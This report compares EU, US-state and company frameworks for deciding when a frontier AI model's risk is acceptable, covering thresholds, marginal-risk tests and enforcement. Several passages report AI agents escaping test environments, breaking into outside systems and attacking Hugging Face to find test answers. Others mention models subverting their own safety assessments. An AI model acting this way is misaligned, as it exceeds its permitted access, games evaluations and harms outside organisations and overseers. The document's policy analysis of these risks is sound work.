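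Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, or soon won't be, the developer must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment before it continues. In the example, limiting the model to vetted firms might be enough.

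The developer sets out its reasoning in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report explains in detail why the risks are acceptable, and includes the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It also describes how the developer decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The report is normally due by the day the model is released, though a developer acting in good faith may submit an interim version then and the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the release.

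The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". CSET criticises this because it limits outside scrutiny. For example, an independent researcher may never learn that the developer used a margin of five points instead of ten.

### Older models as a benchmark

The Code contains one partial substitute for a common level of acceptable risk. A developer may treat a model as a "safe reference model" for a particular risk if the model was on the market before the Code appeared, the developer knows enough about it, and other conditions are met. If a newer model is "similarly safe or safer", its developer is exempt from some duties. For instance, the developer doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access to the newer model after release to study that risk. If the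 comparison holds for every systemic risk the developer has identified, the developer also doesn't have to update the Model Report every six months.

This is a test of marginal risk, since it compares the new model with what people could already use. Like HSE's upper limit for workers, it has the weakness of taking existing risks as its standard. The fact that a model was on the market in July 2025 doesn't show that anyone had found its risks acceptable. The test is still useful for a developer whose new model is no more capable than its old one, because repeating the whole procedure would probably reveal little.

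### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and places most of its duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

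Under California's law, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the law doesn't specify how unlikely a developer has to make such an incident. HSE's limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths, by contrast, includes a maximum frequency.

SB 53 requires the developer to explain how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model. The law doesn't require the developer to justify its thresholds or to hold back a model that crosses them. But if the developer promises in its framework to delay a model in tier 2, it breaks the law by releasing the model anyway.

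The developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons. As the law is worded, it could raise the tier 2 threshold from 50 break-ins to 70, release the model the same week, and publish the change afterwards. It would have to be careful about what it said before publishing the change, because the report due at release must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.

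### New York and Illinois

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling critical harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the prohibition and adopts California's model, in which the developer writes, publishes and follows its own framework.

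A ban on unreasonable risk would have let regulators challenge a developer's level of risk, but it would not have told the developer in advance what level was acceptable. Officials applied similar wording in American environmental statutes very unevenly. The legislators replaced a vague standard with a clearer but narrower duty. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

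Illinois' SB 315 is stricter about checking because it requires annual independent audits from 2028. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but California's legislators removed that requirement. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether the developer ran every test it promised, scored the results as it said it would, and restricted access when a model reached tier 2. Outsiders can rarely check any of this. But if the auditor judges the developer's conduct against the developer's own framework, a lax framework will be easy to satisfy.

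| Rules | Level of acceptable risk? | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | None | Set thresholds, explain them and stop if it can't meet them (voluntary) |
| Article 55, AI Act | None | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| EU Code of Practice | None | Set and justify criteria, add a margin, and proceed only if they are met |
| California, SB 53 | None, though the law defines the size of a catastrophe | Publish a framework describing its thresholds, and follow it |
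| New York, RAISE Act as amended | None | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Illinois, SB 315 | None | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

### What a regulator can find

Most possible violations concern the developer's paperwork or conduct, which a regulator can check without deciding how much risk is too much. The table compares the position of a developer that has signed the EU Code with its position in California.

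| Finding | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has no framework | Departs from Commitment 1 | Violation |
| It has one but didn't follow it | Departs from Commitment 1, and from Commitment 4 if it should have stopped | Violation |
| It gives no justification for its criteria | Departs from Measure 4.1 | No violation, unless it changed the framework without giving reasons |
| It made false or misleading statements | The Commission can fine it for misleading answers to a request for information | Violation, unless it spoke in good faith and reasonably |
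| Its criteria are lax, but documented and followed | Disputed | Probably no violation |

In the EU, departing from the Code isn't an offence in itself, because the Code is voluntary. The Commission would have to show that the developer broke the AI Act. But the developer would have lost its main evidence of compliance and would need to explain what it did instead.

At least once a year after a model goes on sale, signatories must also assess whether they have followed their framework. The assessment must include each departure and the reasons for it. California relies more on employees to expose failures. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for addressing critical safety risks if they report a violation to the state's Attorney General, who alone can sue for a penalty.

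### Lax criteria that the developer follows

Suppose another developer sets the tier 2 threshold at 95 break-ins out of 100, writes ten pages defending that figure, and follows its framework exactly. Its model breaks into 80 of the 100 networks, and the developer sells it to anyone who pays.

The developer has a reasonable case that it complies with the Code. CSET reads the Code as letting providers decide what level of risk is acceptable. The drafters required providers to assess four specific risks and could have set a maximum level for each, but they didn't. A company that faces a large fine should also be able to know beforehand what the law prohibits. If the AI Office could reject any criterion it thought too weak, it would in effect be setting a threshold after the model had gone on sale.

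The Commission could reply that the tiers must be "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A tier that leaves the model unrestricted until it can break into almost every network does little to mitigate systemic risk. The developer must also show that its criteria ensure an acceptable risk, and it can write ten pages of argument without showing this. One of the Code's recitals directs readers to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Since following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, the Commission could also rely directly on the duty in Article 55.

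The Commission's case against a developer this careless is much stronger than it would be against one that chose 60 break-ins where a cautious developer chose 50. To object to 60, the AI Office would need its own standard, but the glossary mostly refers it back to the industry. "Appropriate" measures can include best practice, which the Code defines as what providers of these models accept as best. The AI Office can compare a developer that uses 95 with five others that use 50, but if all six use 95, it has to argue that the whole industry falls short of the Code's purpose. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, so a few competitors could largely set the practice by which the AI Office judges them.

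Under SB 53, the Attorney General would have little basis to object to a threshold of 95, because the developer published and followed it. The Attorney General could still act if the developer claimed without a reasonable basis that its safeguards made a catastrophe very unlikely, since the law prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The duty to follow one's own framework also makes precise promises risky. A breach is clear if a developer promised to restrict any model above 50 break-ins and didn't, but hard to show if it promised only to "consider additional safeguards". Companies already have commercial reasons to choose weak criteria, as Norway's offshore operators did, and this duty adds a legal one. A duty to justify the criteria reduces the problem, because it is hard to argue that a vague promise ensures that a risk is acceptable.

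### Powers and penalties

The duties in Article 55 began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's main powers. The Commission can request documents, access a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures. It can also impose fines up to the same maximum as for high-risk systems. In serious cases, it can restrict a model or have the provider withdraw it.

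For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, the highest European fine would be 3% of that, or $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. California's penalty may still matter because a lawsuit would be embarrassing, but the fine alone is unlikely to outweigh the income from releasing a successful model a few weeks earlier.

Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the procedure in force since 10 August 2026. It covers how providers give the Commission technical access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how a provider can respond to preliminary findings before any fine. The AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds that people who work with providers can report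 possible violations through a confidential whistleblowing tool.

The Commission prefers to begin with technical compliance dialogues with providers, which it calls its "first tool of choice", and plans to use its more formal powers where these talks aren't enough. This could help with criteria that are weak but defensible, because officials can ask why a tier is set at 60 without having to prove that 60 is illegal. The disadvantage is that outsiders don't learn which answers satisfied the officials.

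Either approach needs skilled staff. The chairs of the drafting group wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office has far fewer companies to supervise than Cal/OSHA had plants at the time of the Richmond fire, but it has to examine arguments about models that change every few months.

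### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests concerned safety, security and how the companies train their models, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) describes such requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

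They followed a series of incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, got out of test environments. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* recounts that an agent found an unknown flaw in the test set-up, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the solutions to its test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems.

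Incidents like these give the AI Office a chance to question a developer's criteria. Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss can oblige the developer to review its framework and update its Model Report. If the developer had argued that its risks were acceptable partly because its test environments were secure, it would have to explain why the risks are still acceptable.

It isn't clear that the Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers dispute how far the Commission's authority extends (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), arguing that the Act applies to models on the market, not to models in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.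 The Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release. The Commission could therefore argue that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to manage these risks when they signed it. The companies could answer that a voluntary code can't extend the law, and a court might well agree.

On 6 November, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them took place in Europe, and which models were involved, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In her view, the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

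She also said that the companies had answered the August requests and that the AI Office was analysing the answers. By her account, the requests covered the companies' existing measures, their use of outside experts to test models, and their monitoring of models after release. These topics concern whether a developer carried out the required steps. Hardwareluxx reported in October that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty. In November, Virkkunen still spoke of formal investigations only as a possibility.

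## How frontier developers decide that a model's risk is acceptable

A developer could state the highest yearly probability of a catastrophe it will accept, as HSE does for an accident that kills 50 people. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined the frameworks of twelve AI companies and found no such figure. Companies instead ask whether a model has a particular dangerous ability, or how much it adds to existing risks.

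### Capability thresholds

To set a capability threshold, the developer works out how a model could contribute to a disaster, then picks an ability that the disaster would require. Meta, for example, wants to prevent fully automated break-ins to well-protected corporate networks. One ability that would enable them is solving complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional. The developer tests the model for the ability and, if the model lacks it, releases the model with ordinary safeguards. If the model has it, the developer adds the safeguards it promised for that level of capability or withholds the model from release.

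Some thresholds are quite precise. OpenAI's framework has one for AI that speeds up its own development. A model crosses it if an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. But Stelling and colleagues found few or no quantitative thresholds at eight of the twelve companies. A typical threshold was "meaningful uplift", with no explanation of how much help is meaningful.

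The method assumes that testers brought out the model's full ability, that the safeguards work and, less obviously, that the risk just below the threshold is acceptable. Suppose a developer tests its models on 100 simulated company networks and restricts any model that breaks into 50 or more. Suppose also that criminals make 500 attempts a year with whatever model it sells, and that real networks are as vulnerable as the simulated ones. A model that breaks into 40 networks stays unrestricted, so about 200 attacks succeed. A model that breaks into 60 gets safeguards that stop 95% of the attempts, and about 15 of the remaining 25 succeed. The less capable model does far more damage, but the method doesn't require the developer to calculate either figure.

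This advantage disappears if the safeguards stop fewer than a third of the attempts. Safeguards can also be missing without anyone noticing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, went unnoticed for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such lapses, including about two weeks in which one of the company's most capable models ran without classifiers to block dangerous biological requests.

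### Marginal risk and its baselines

In a marginal-risk test, the developer estimates how much harm people could do with the model and without it, and releases the model if the difference is small. The developer is assuming that the harm people could do without the model would happen anyway.

The amount of risk a new model appears to add depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose criminals could carry out 120 successful attacks a year with the new model, 110 with a rival's model, 100 with the developer's previous model and 40 with only a search engine. The new model adds 9% to the risk compared with the rival's model, 20% compared with the developer's previous model and 200% compared with a search engine alone.

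Comparing a model's risk with that of a rival's model is reasonable if criminals can already use the rival's model and nobody can withdraw it, because holding back a similar model would then protect few people. The argument is weaker when a developer compares the new model with its own previous one, which the developer could restrict or withdraw.

Several companies' frameworks include comparisons with existing models or competitors' practices. Meta's commitment to stop development applies to models that "uniquely enable" a disaster, so a model that only matches existing ones wouldn't trigger it. The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed let the companies consider competitors' practices when judging whether their safeguards are adequate. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry.

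### How every release can pass while the risk grows

Suppose the best model on the market creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe per year, and a developer may release a new model if it raises the risk by no more than 20%. If every release uses the full allowance and becomes the next baseline, the yearly risk after n releases is

r = 1.2ⁿ / 10,000

| Release | Increase over the previous model | Yearly risk | Compared with the start |
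|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20% | 1 in 8,333 | 1.2 times |
| 4th | 20% | 1 in 4,823 | 2.1 times |
| 8th | 20% | 1 in 2,326 | 4.3 times |
| 13th | 20% | 1 in 935 | 10.7 times |

With four releases a year, the risk grows more than tenfold in just over three years, and every release passes. The second release would have failed if the developer had kept the original model as its baseline, and the ninth would have exceeded a fixed limit of 1 in 2,000.

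The risk needn't grow like this, because better safeguards could reduce it between releases. But a developer that only compares each model with the last one wouldn't know whether the risk had grown. Nor could anyone reliably measure a 20% increase in the chance of a catastrophe, given that the ASSURANCE teams' risk estimates for an ordinary ammonia store mostly differed by factors of 10 to 100.

The same thing can happen across companies. If five developers each release a model that adds a fifth of the original risk, the total doubles. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would reduce the total by only a tenth, although withdrawing all five would halve it.

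### Twelve frameworks compared

For the organisation SaferAI, Stelling and her co-authors scored the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. The table shows some of the results, and its last row gives the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best practice found for every criterion.

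| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 54% | 39% | 75% |

How clearly companies say what risk they accept falls under risk analysis and evaluation, where Anthropic scores below OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic comes first overall because of its governance and safeguards, so the overall ranking doesn't show which companies are clearest about the risk they accept. Copying competitors would help least in risk analysis and evaluation, where even an imaginary company that did so would score only 39%.

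All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they tolerate. Meta scored highest, at 22%, for listing the outcomes it wants to prevent. xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, and OpenAI defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both definitions, like the one in California's law, specify the size of the harm but don't limit its probability. Google DeepMind explicitly sets no acceptance criteria for its thresholds for misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) because it considers those thresholds exploratory.

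Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies wrote, which may differ from what the companies do. For example, xAI promised to publish evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without the usual report. Companies also get credit for including a commitment, so one could score well with a threshold set far too high. xAI's score does reflect its removal of specific capability thresholds. Its draft framework contained them, and Grok 4 exceeded them on hacking tests, but the final version of August 2025 left them out.

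Other assessors can reach quite different results. The AI Lab Watch project gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, partly because it also considered evidence outside the frameworks. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The low scores also partly reflect a demanding standard, since the criteria describe what older industries developed over decades. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that was scored.

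### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this a commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

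Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged this situation had "not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's policy lists four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, and one for AI that could automate or greatly speed up research. For each, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, or that their systems won't carry out the sabotage. If Anthropic lacks such an argument for its own work, it promises to delay that work only in limited circumstances. These involve a "highly capable" model, which for now means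 one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Yes, until it can make a strong argument or loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong safety arguments | Yes, until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs |
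| A competitor is equally advanced and has weak safeguards | No |

In the last case Anthropic can still decide to wait, but it hasn't promised to. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the risk report. Anthropic must then explain how it compares with its competitors, its models' benefits, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If it considers a model's absolute risk significant, it must say so. These disclosures are more open than lowering a safeguard because a rival has, but Anthropic still treats its competitors' risks as unavoidable, and they could treat Anthropic's the same way. Since April 2026, Anthropic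 has also let the Trust request an external review of risk reports.

People disagree about whether outsiders should have seen the change coming. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the person who led the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the post also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A critic replied on LessWrong that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a massive change. A careful reader of the old policy could have known that the promise might weaken, but could hardly have predicted that Anthropic would change it before any competitor forced it to.

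### Claude Opus 5 and the threshold for new weapons

Even when a threshold stays in place, its wording can change. Under version 3.0, a model crosses the higher weapons threshold if it can "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, instead counts a model as crossing the threshold if it can replace scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

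Anthropic had already used similar wording for the earlier Opus 4.8 and called it a clarification. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that the change made the test harder to meet, so a model could meet the old test but not the new one. Replacing a leading specialist does seem harder than giving a team significant help. But the newer wording is broader in another respect, because it no longer requires damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

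Opus 5 did about as well on the automated biology tests as Mythos 5, the stronger model Anthropic compared it with, and sometimes better. On a test of RNA sequence design, its average result beat at least three quarters of 57 human specialists. Anthropic had decided in advance that this would count as a notable level of capability, but it regards such tests as early indicators that aren't enough on their own to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

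The system card gives more weight to a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins. The proteins had to bind one muscle-regulating protein but not a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 produced all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts. One produced 17 unranked designs and the other produced none, because the model kept getting stuck checking its own work. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 in this area and did not cross the threshold.

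The conclusion may be right, but three runs are weak evidence, and a problem with self-checking might be easy to fix. Anthropic also skipped expert red-teaming and trials with human participants, on the grounds that Opus 5 wasn't more capable than Mythos 5. Those tests could have helped show whether that was true. An outsider who knew only the benchmarks and scores would have had trouble predicting the decision.

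### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates the risk that a misaligned model will contribute to a catastrophe on its own initiative, and it gives this rating in words. It called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible" and the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 again rated the risk very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The label can stay the same while the risk rises, because "very low" may cover a wide range of probabilities.

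Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had already rated as very low. It found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and had no new worrying tendencies. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, and it is safer than allowing a small increase in risk with each new model. However, any mistake in the rating of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

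Within weeks Anthropic had reason to doubt these ratings. On 30 July it disclosed the three break-ins its models had carried out during tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of the institute's own tests. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the incidents don't show how the models behave in ordinary use.

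Anthropic then changed the rating to "low" in its August risk report. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gave the same rating and attributed it to greater uncertainty after the incidents. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an analysis on LessWrong, notes that Anthropic hadn't reviewed the transcripts of the UK institute's incident when it published the August report.

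Raising a rating because of uncertainty is good practice, but the rating doesn't determine whether Anthropic releases a model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the worse rating, and version 3.0 of its policy doesn't specify a rating that would prevent a release. An outsider could have guessed that the incidents would count against the models, but not which rating Anthropic would choose or what effect it would have.

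Hacking itself has no rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that it isn't one of the policy's four threat models, although it accounts for more of the report's changes than anything else. Readers know about many of these problems only because Anthropic published them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi, previously sceptical of the reports, credits the company with revealing alarming information that it didn't have to disclose.

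### OpenAI's promise to halt development

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels called "High" and "Critical". In the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at a Critical threshold but didn't say whether it would withdraw a model already in use.

The framework was much less clear about what would end a halt. OpenAI described the security measures for High models in detail but not those for Critical ones, and declined to state how much security would be enough. It aimed to prevent misuse by making its safeguards hard to bypass, by detecting harmful activity and by giving access only to vetted users. It listed safeguards that could serve these aims for High models but did not commit to them, and it reserved the right to decide whether to seek outside verification.

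OpenAI listed five qualities it would want to establish for misaligned models, such as being unable to carry out tasks on their own, but gave no measurable thresholds.

OpenAI set all these criteria itself. An outsider could predict from the framework that a Critical rating would stop development, but not how long the halt would last or which safeguards would allow development to resume.

### Why developers avoid numbers

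Developers argue that the science of risk assessment isn't ready. Cohere excludes the risk of AI systems acting or replicating on their own from its framework because it considers the methods for estimating their likelihood immature. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and the most accurate tests changed often. It now also considers fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid. It admits that this flexibility is a problem because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer to solve this by having third parties decide which developers' arguments are adequate.

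Stelling and colleagues answer that a company without a stated limit still accepts some level of risk, which it sets by choosing its safeguards. Outsiders then struggle to examine that level or notice when it rises. If the company published a limit, they could at least see when it weakened that limit, even if nobody could measure the risk precisely.

Developers have a good case for not setting a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe, because there is almost no record from which to estimate it. Their case is much weaker for safeguards. A company can count how often skilled testers get past its filters, and could promise to withhold a model if they succeed in more than 1% of attempts. Stelling and colleagues found no company with such a measurable requirement. Attackers keep adapting, which is one reason Anthropic gives for not guaranteeing that its protections will hold, so a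 company that made this promise would have to repeat the test after release. The results would not tell it the probability of a catastrophe, but they would let everyone see whether it had kept its promise.

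## Proposals for common risk thresholds for frontier AI

If each developer of frontier AI chooses its own criteria, a cautious company and a careless one can both call their models' risks acceptable. A common risk threshold would hold them to the same limit, stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung set out the arguments for and against such thresholds. They want developers to start using them, but not yet as a strict rule for what developers may release.

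### What a threshold would add

Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company that built the model. Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk threshold limits this harm directly, whereas a capability threshold helps only if the capability it restricts is dangerous. They conclude that risk thresholds could align companies' conduct with public concern. That follows only if the public, or someone acting for it, has a say in the level, because a company could also set a threshold to suit itself.

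A threshold would also give risk estimates consequences. Without one, a developer can estimate that its model creates a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of disaster, file the figure and release the model. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, it would have to add safeguards and estimate the risk again. Because the limit is set before the estimate, the developer can't decide afterward that 1 in 1,000 is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues admit that a limit gives developers more reason to produce low estimates.

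If a developer measures the risks of cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it can notice when it accepts, for example, ten times as much risk from one as from the other. Koessler and colleagues concede that the developer could see this from the estimates alone, but a common limit would oblige it to respond. A regulator that sets a risk threshold also doesn't need to prescribe particular safeguards, which could soon be out of date, but it has to check every estimate and may have to make its own.

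### The objections

The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks well. There are few past incidents to learn from, and experts poorly understand why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might attack and where society is vulnerable. They could fix that split by sharing information, but sharing wouldn't make up for the lack of past incidents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, adds a difficulty that older industries don't have. Its paper *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* points out that an AI system might actively subvert its own safety assessment, which a reactor can't do.

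Another objection is that AI models, like electricity, have too many uses for the developer to foresee or be responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law already deals with this, since courts don't hold people responsible for everything they cause. A regulator could limit the threshold to single events that cause large-scale harm, where no other company stands between the developer and the user. This limit is workable, but it leaves out harms that build up gradually, such as a loss of trust in what people read.

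To counter the incentive to produce low estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or that developers use outside assessors and give each of them only part of the question. For a biological attack, separate assessors could estimate how much the model helps with the idea, the acquisition of material, its multiplication, its formulation and its release. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily tell which answer would get the model under the limit. However, small errors in the same direction compound. If five probabilities are each 20% too low, their product is about a third of the true figure.

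The last objection is that setting thresholds requires value judgments, such as how much to spend to save a life, how much future generations count and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make these judgments implicitly whenever they release a model. That is a good reason to discuss them openly, but it doesn't show that people would agree on them.

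The debate since 2024 has produced more methods than answers to these objections. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues published a catalogue of unsolved problems in managing frontier AI risk, deliberately without proposing solutions. It has separate entries for setting criteria and for determining whether a risk is acceptable.

### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues want developers to keep making most of their decisions with capability thresholds, because tests of a model's abilities are more reliable than estimates of risk. The risk threshold would help determine where to set them. First, the developer or a regulator chooses the risk threshold. The developer then builds a risk model, which maps the steps from an ability to the harm, such as from knowledge of biology to a released weapon. Finally, the developer sets the capability threshold at the level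 of ability where the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold without further safeguards.

US nuclear regulators already use risk goals in a similar way, to decide whether to propose new requirements for power stations. In 2024, AI companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a disaster and gave little attention to how likely that was. Using risk goals this way would correct that omission. Ignoring likelihood can make a capability threshold too lax, or too strict if would-be attackers lack access to the model or society has good defences.

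Koessler and colleagues say that for now risk thresholds should "inform, but not determine" decisions. A developer might keep a capability threshold that seems too lax because the capability has large benefits, or because it distrusts the risk estimate. A developer that exceeds a risk threshold might only have to notify its board or a regulator, or commission further tests. This flexibility is sensible when an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, but it weakens the argument about motivated reasoning. A company that may overrule its threshold can still convince itself that a release is justified, although it would have to do so with someone else's knowledge.

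### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion

Few people have proposed numerical thresholds. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, based theirs on limits used in other industries. They took a catastrophe to mean at least 1,000 deaths, based on Anthropic's policy at the time, which defined it as, for example, thousands of deaths. They then used a 2016 survey by Flamberg and others to find the maximum frequency that regulators set for accidents of that size, which ranged from one in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years.

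They tentatively suggested that AI companies choose a figure in this range as the threshold for their highest safety level, and a figure 100 times lower for the level below it. A company that chose 1 in 10,000 for the highest level would use 1 in 1,000,000 for the next one down. Both figures apply to the risk before safeguards, so crossing them would trigger stronger protection but wouldn't by itself forbid a release.

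The table shows limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people. It includes some of the limits already applied to the mixing room, extended to an accident of this size.

| Limit | Highest yearly frequency for 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| HSE, 1991 | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE's later limit, extended from 50 deaths | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hong Kong, process plants | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Netherlands, process plants | 1 in 1 billion |
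| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 1 billion |
| Czech Republic, hazardous facilities | 1 in 10 billion |

About half of the range can come from the choice of how strictly to limit large accidents. Hong Kong and the Netherlands allow the same frequency for an accident that kills one person, but the Dutch limit falls faster as the death toll rises, because Dutch regulators are more averse to large accidents. At 1,000 deaths, the Dutch limit is one-thousandth of Hong Kong's, although neither government knows more about chemical plants than the other.

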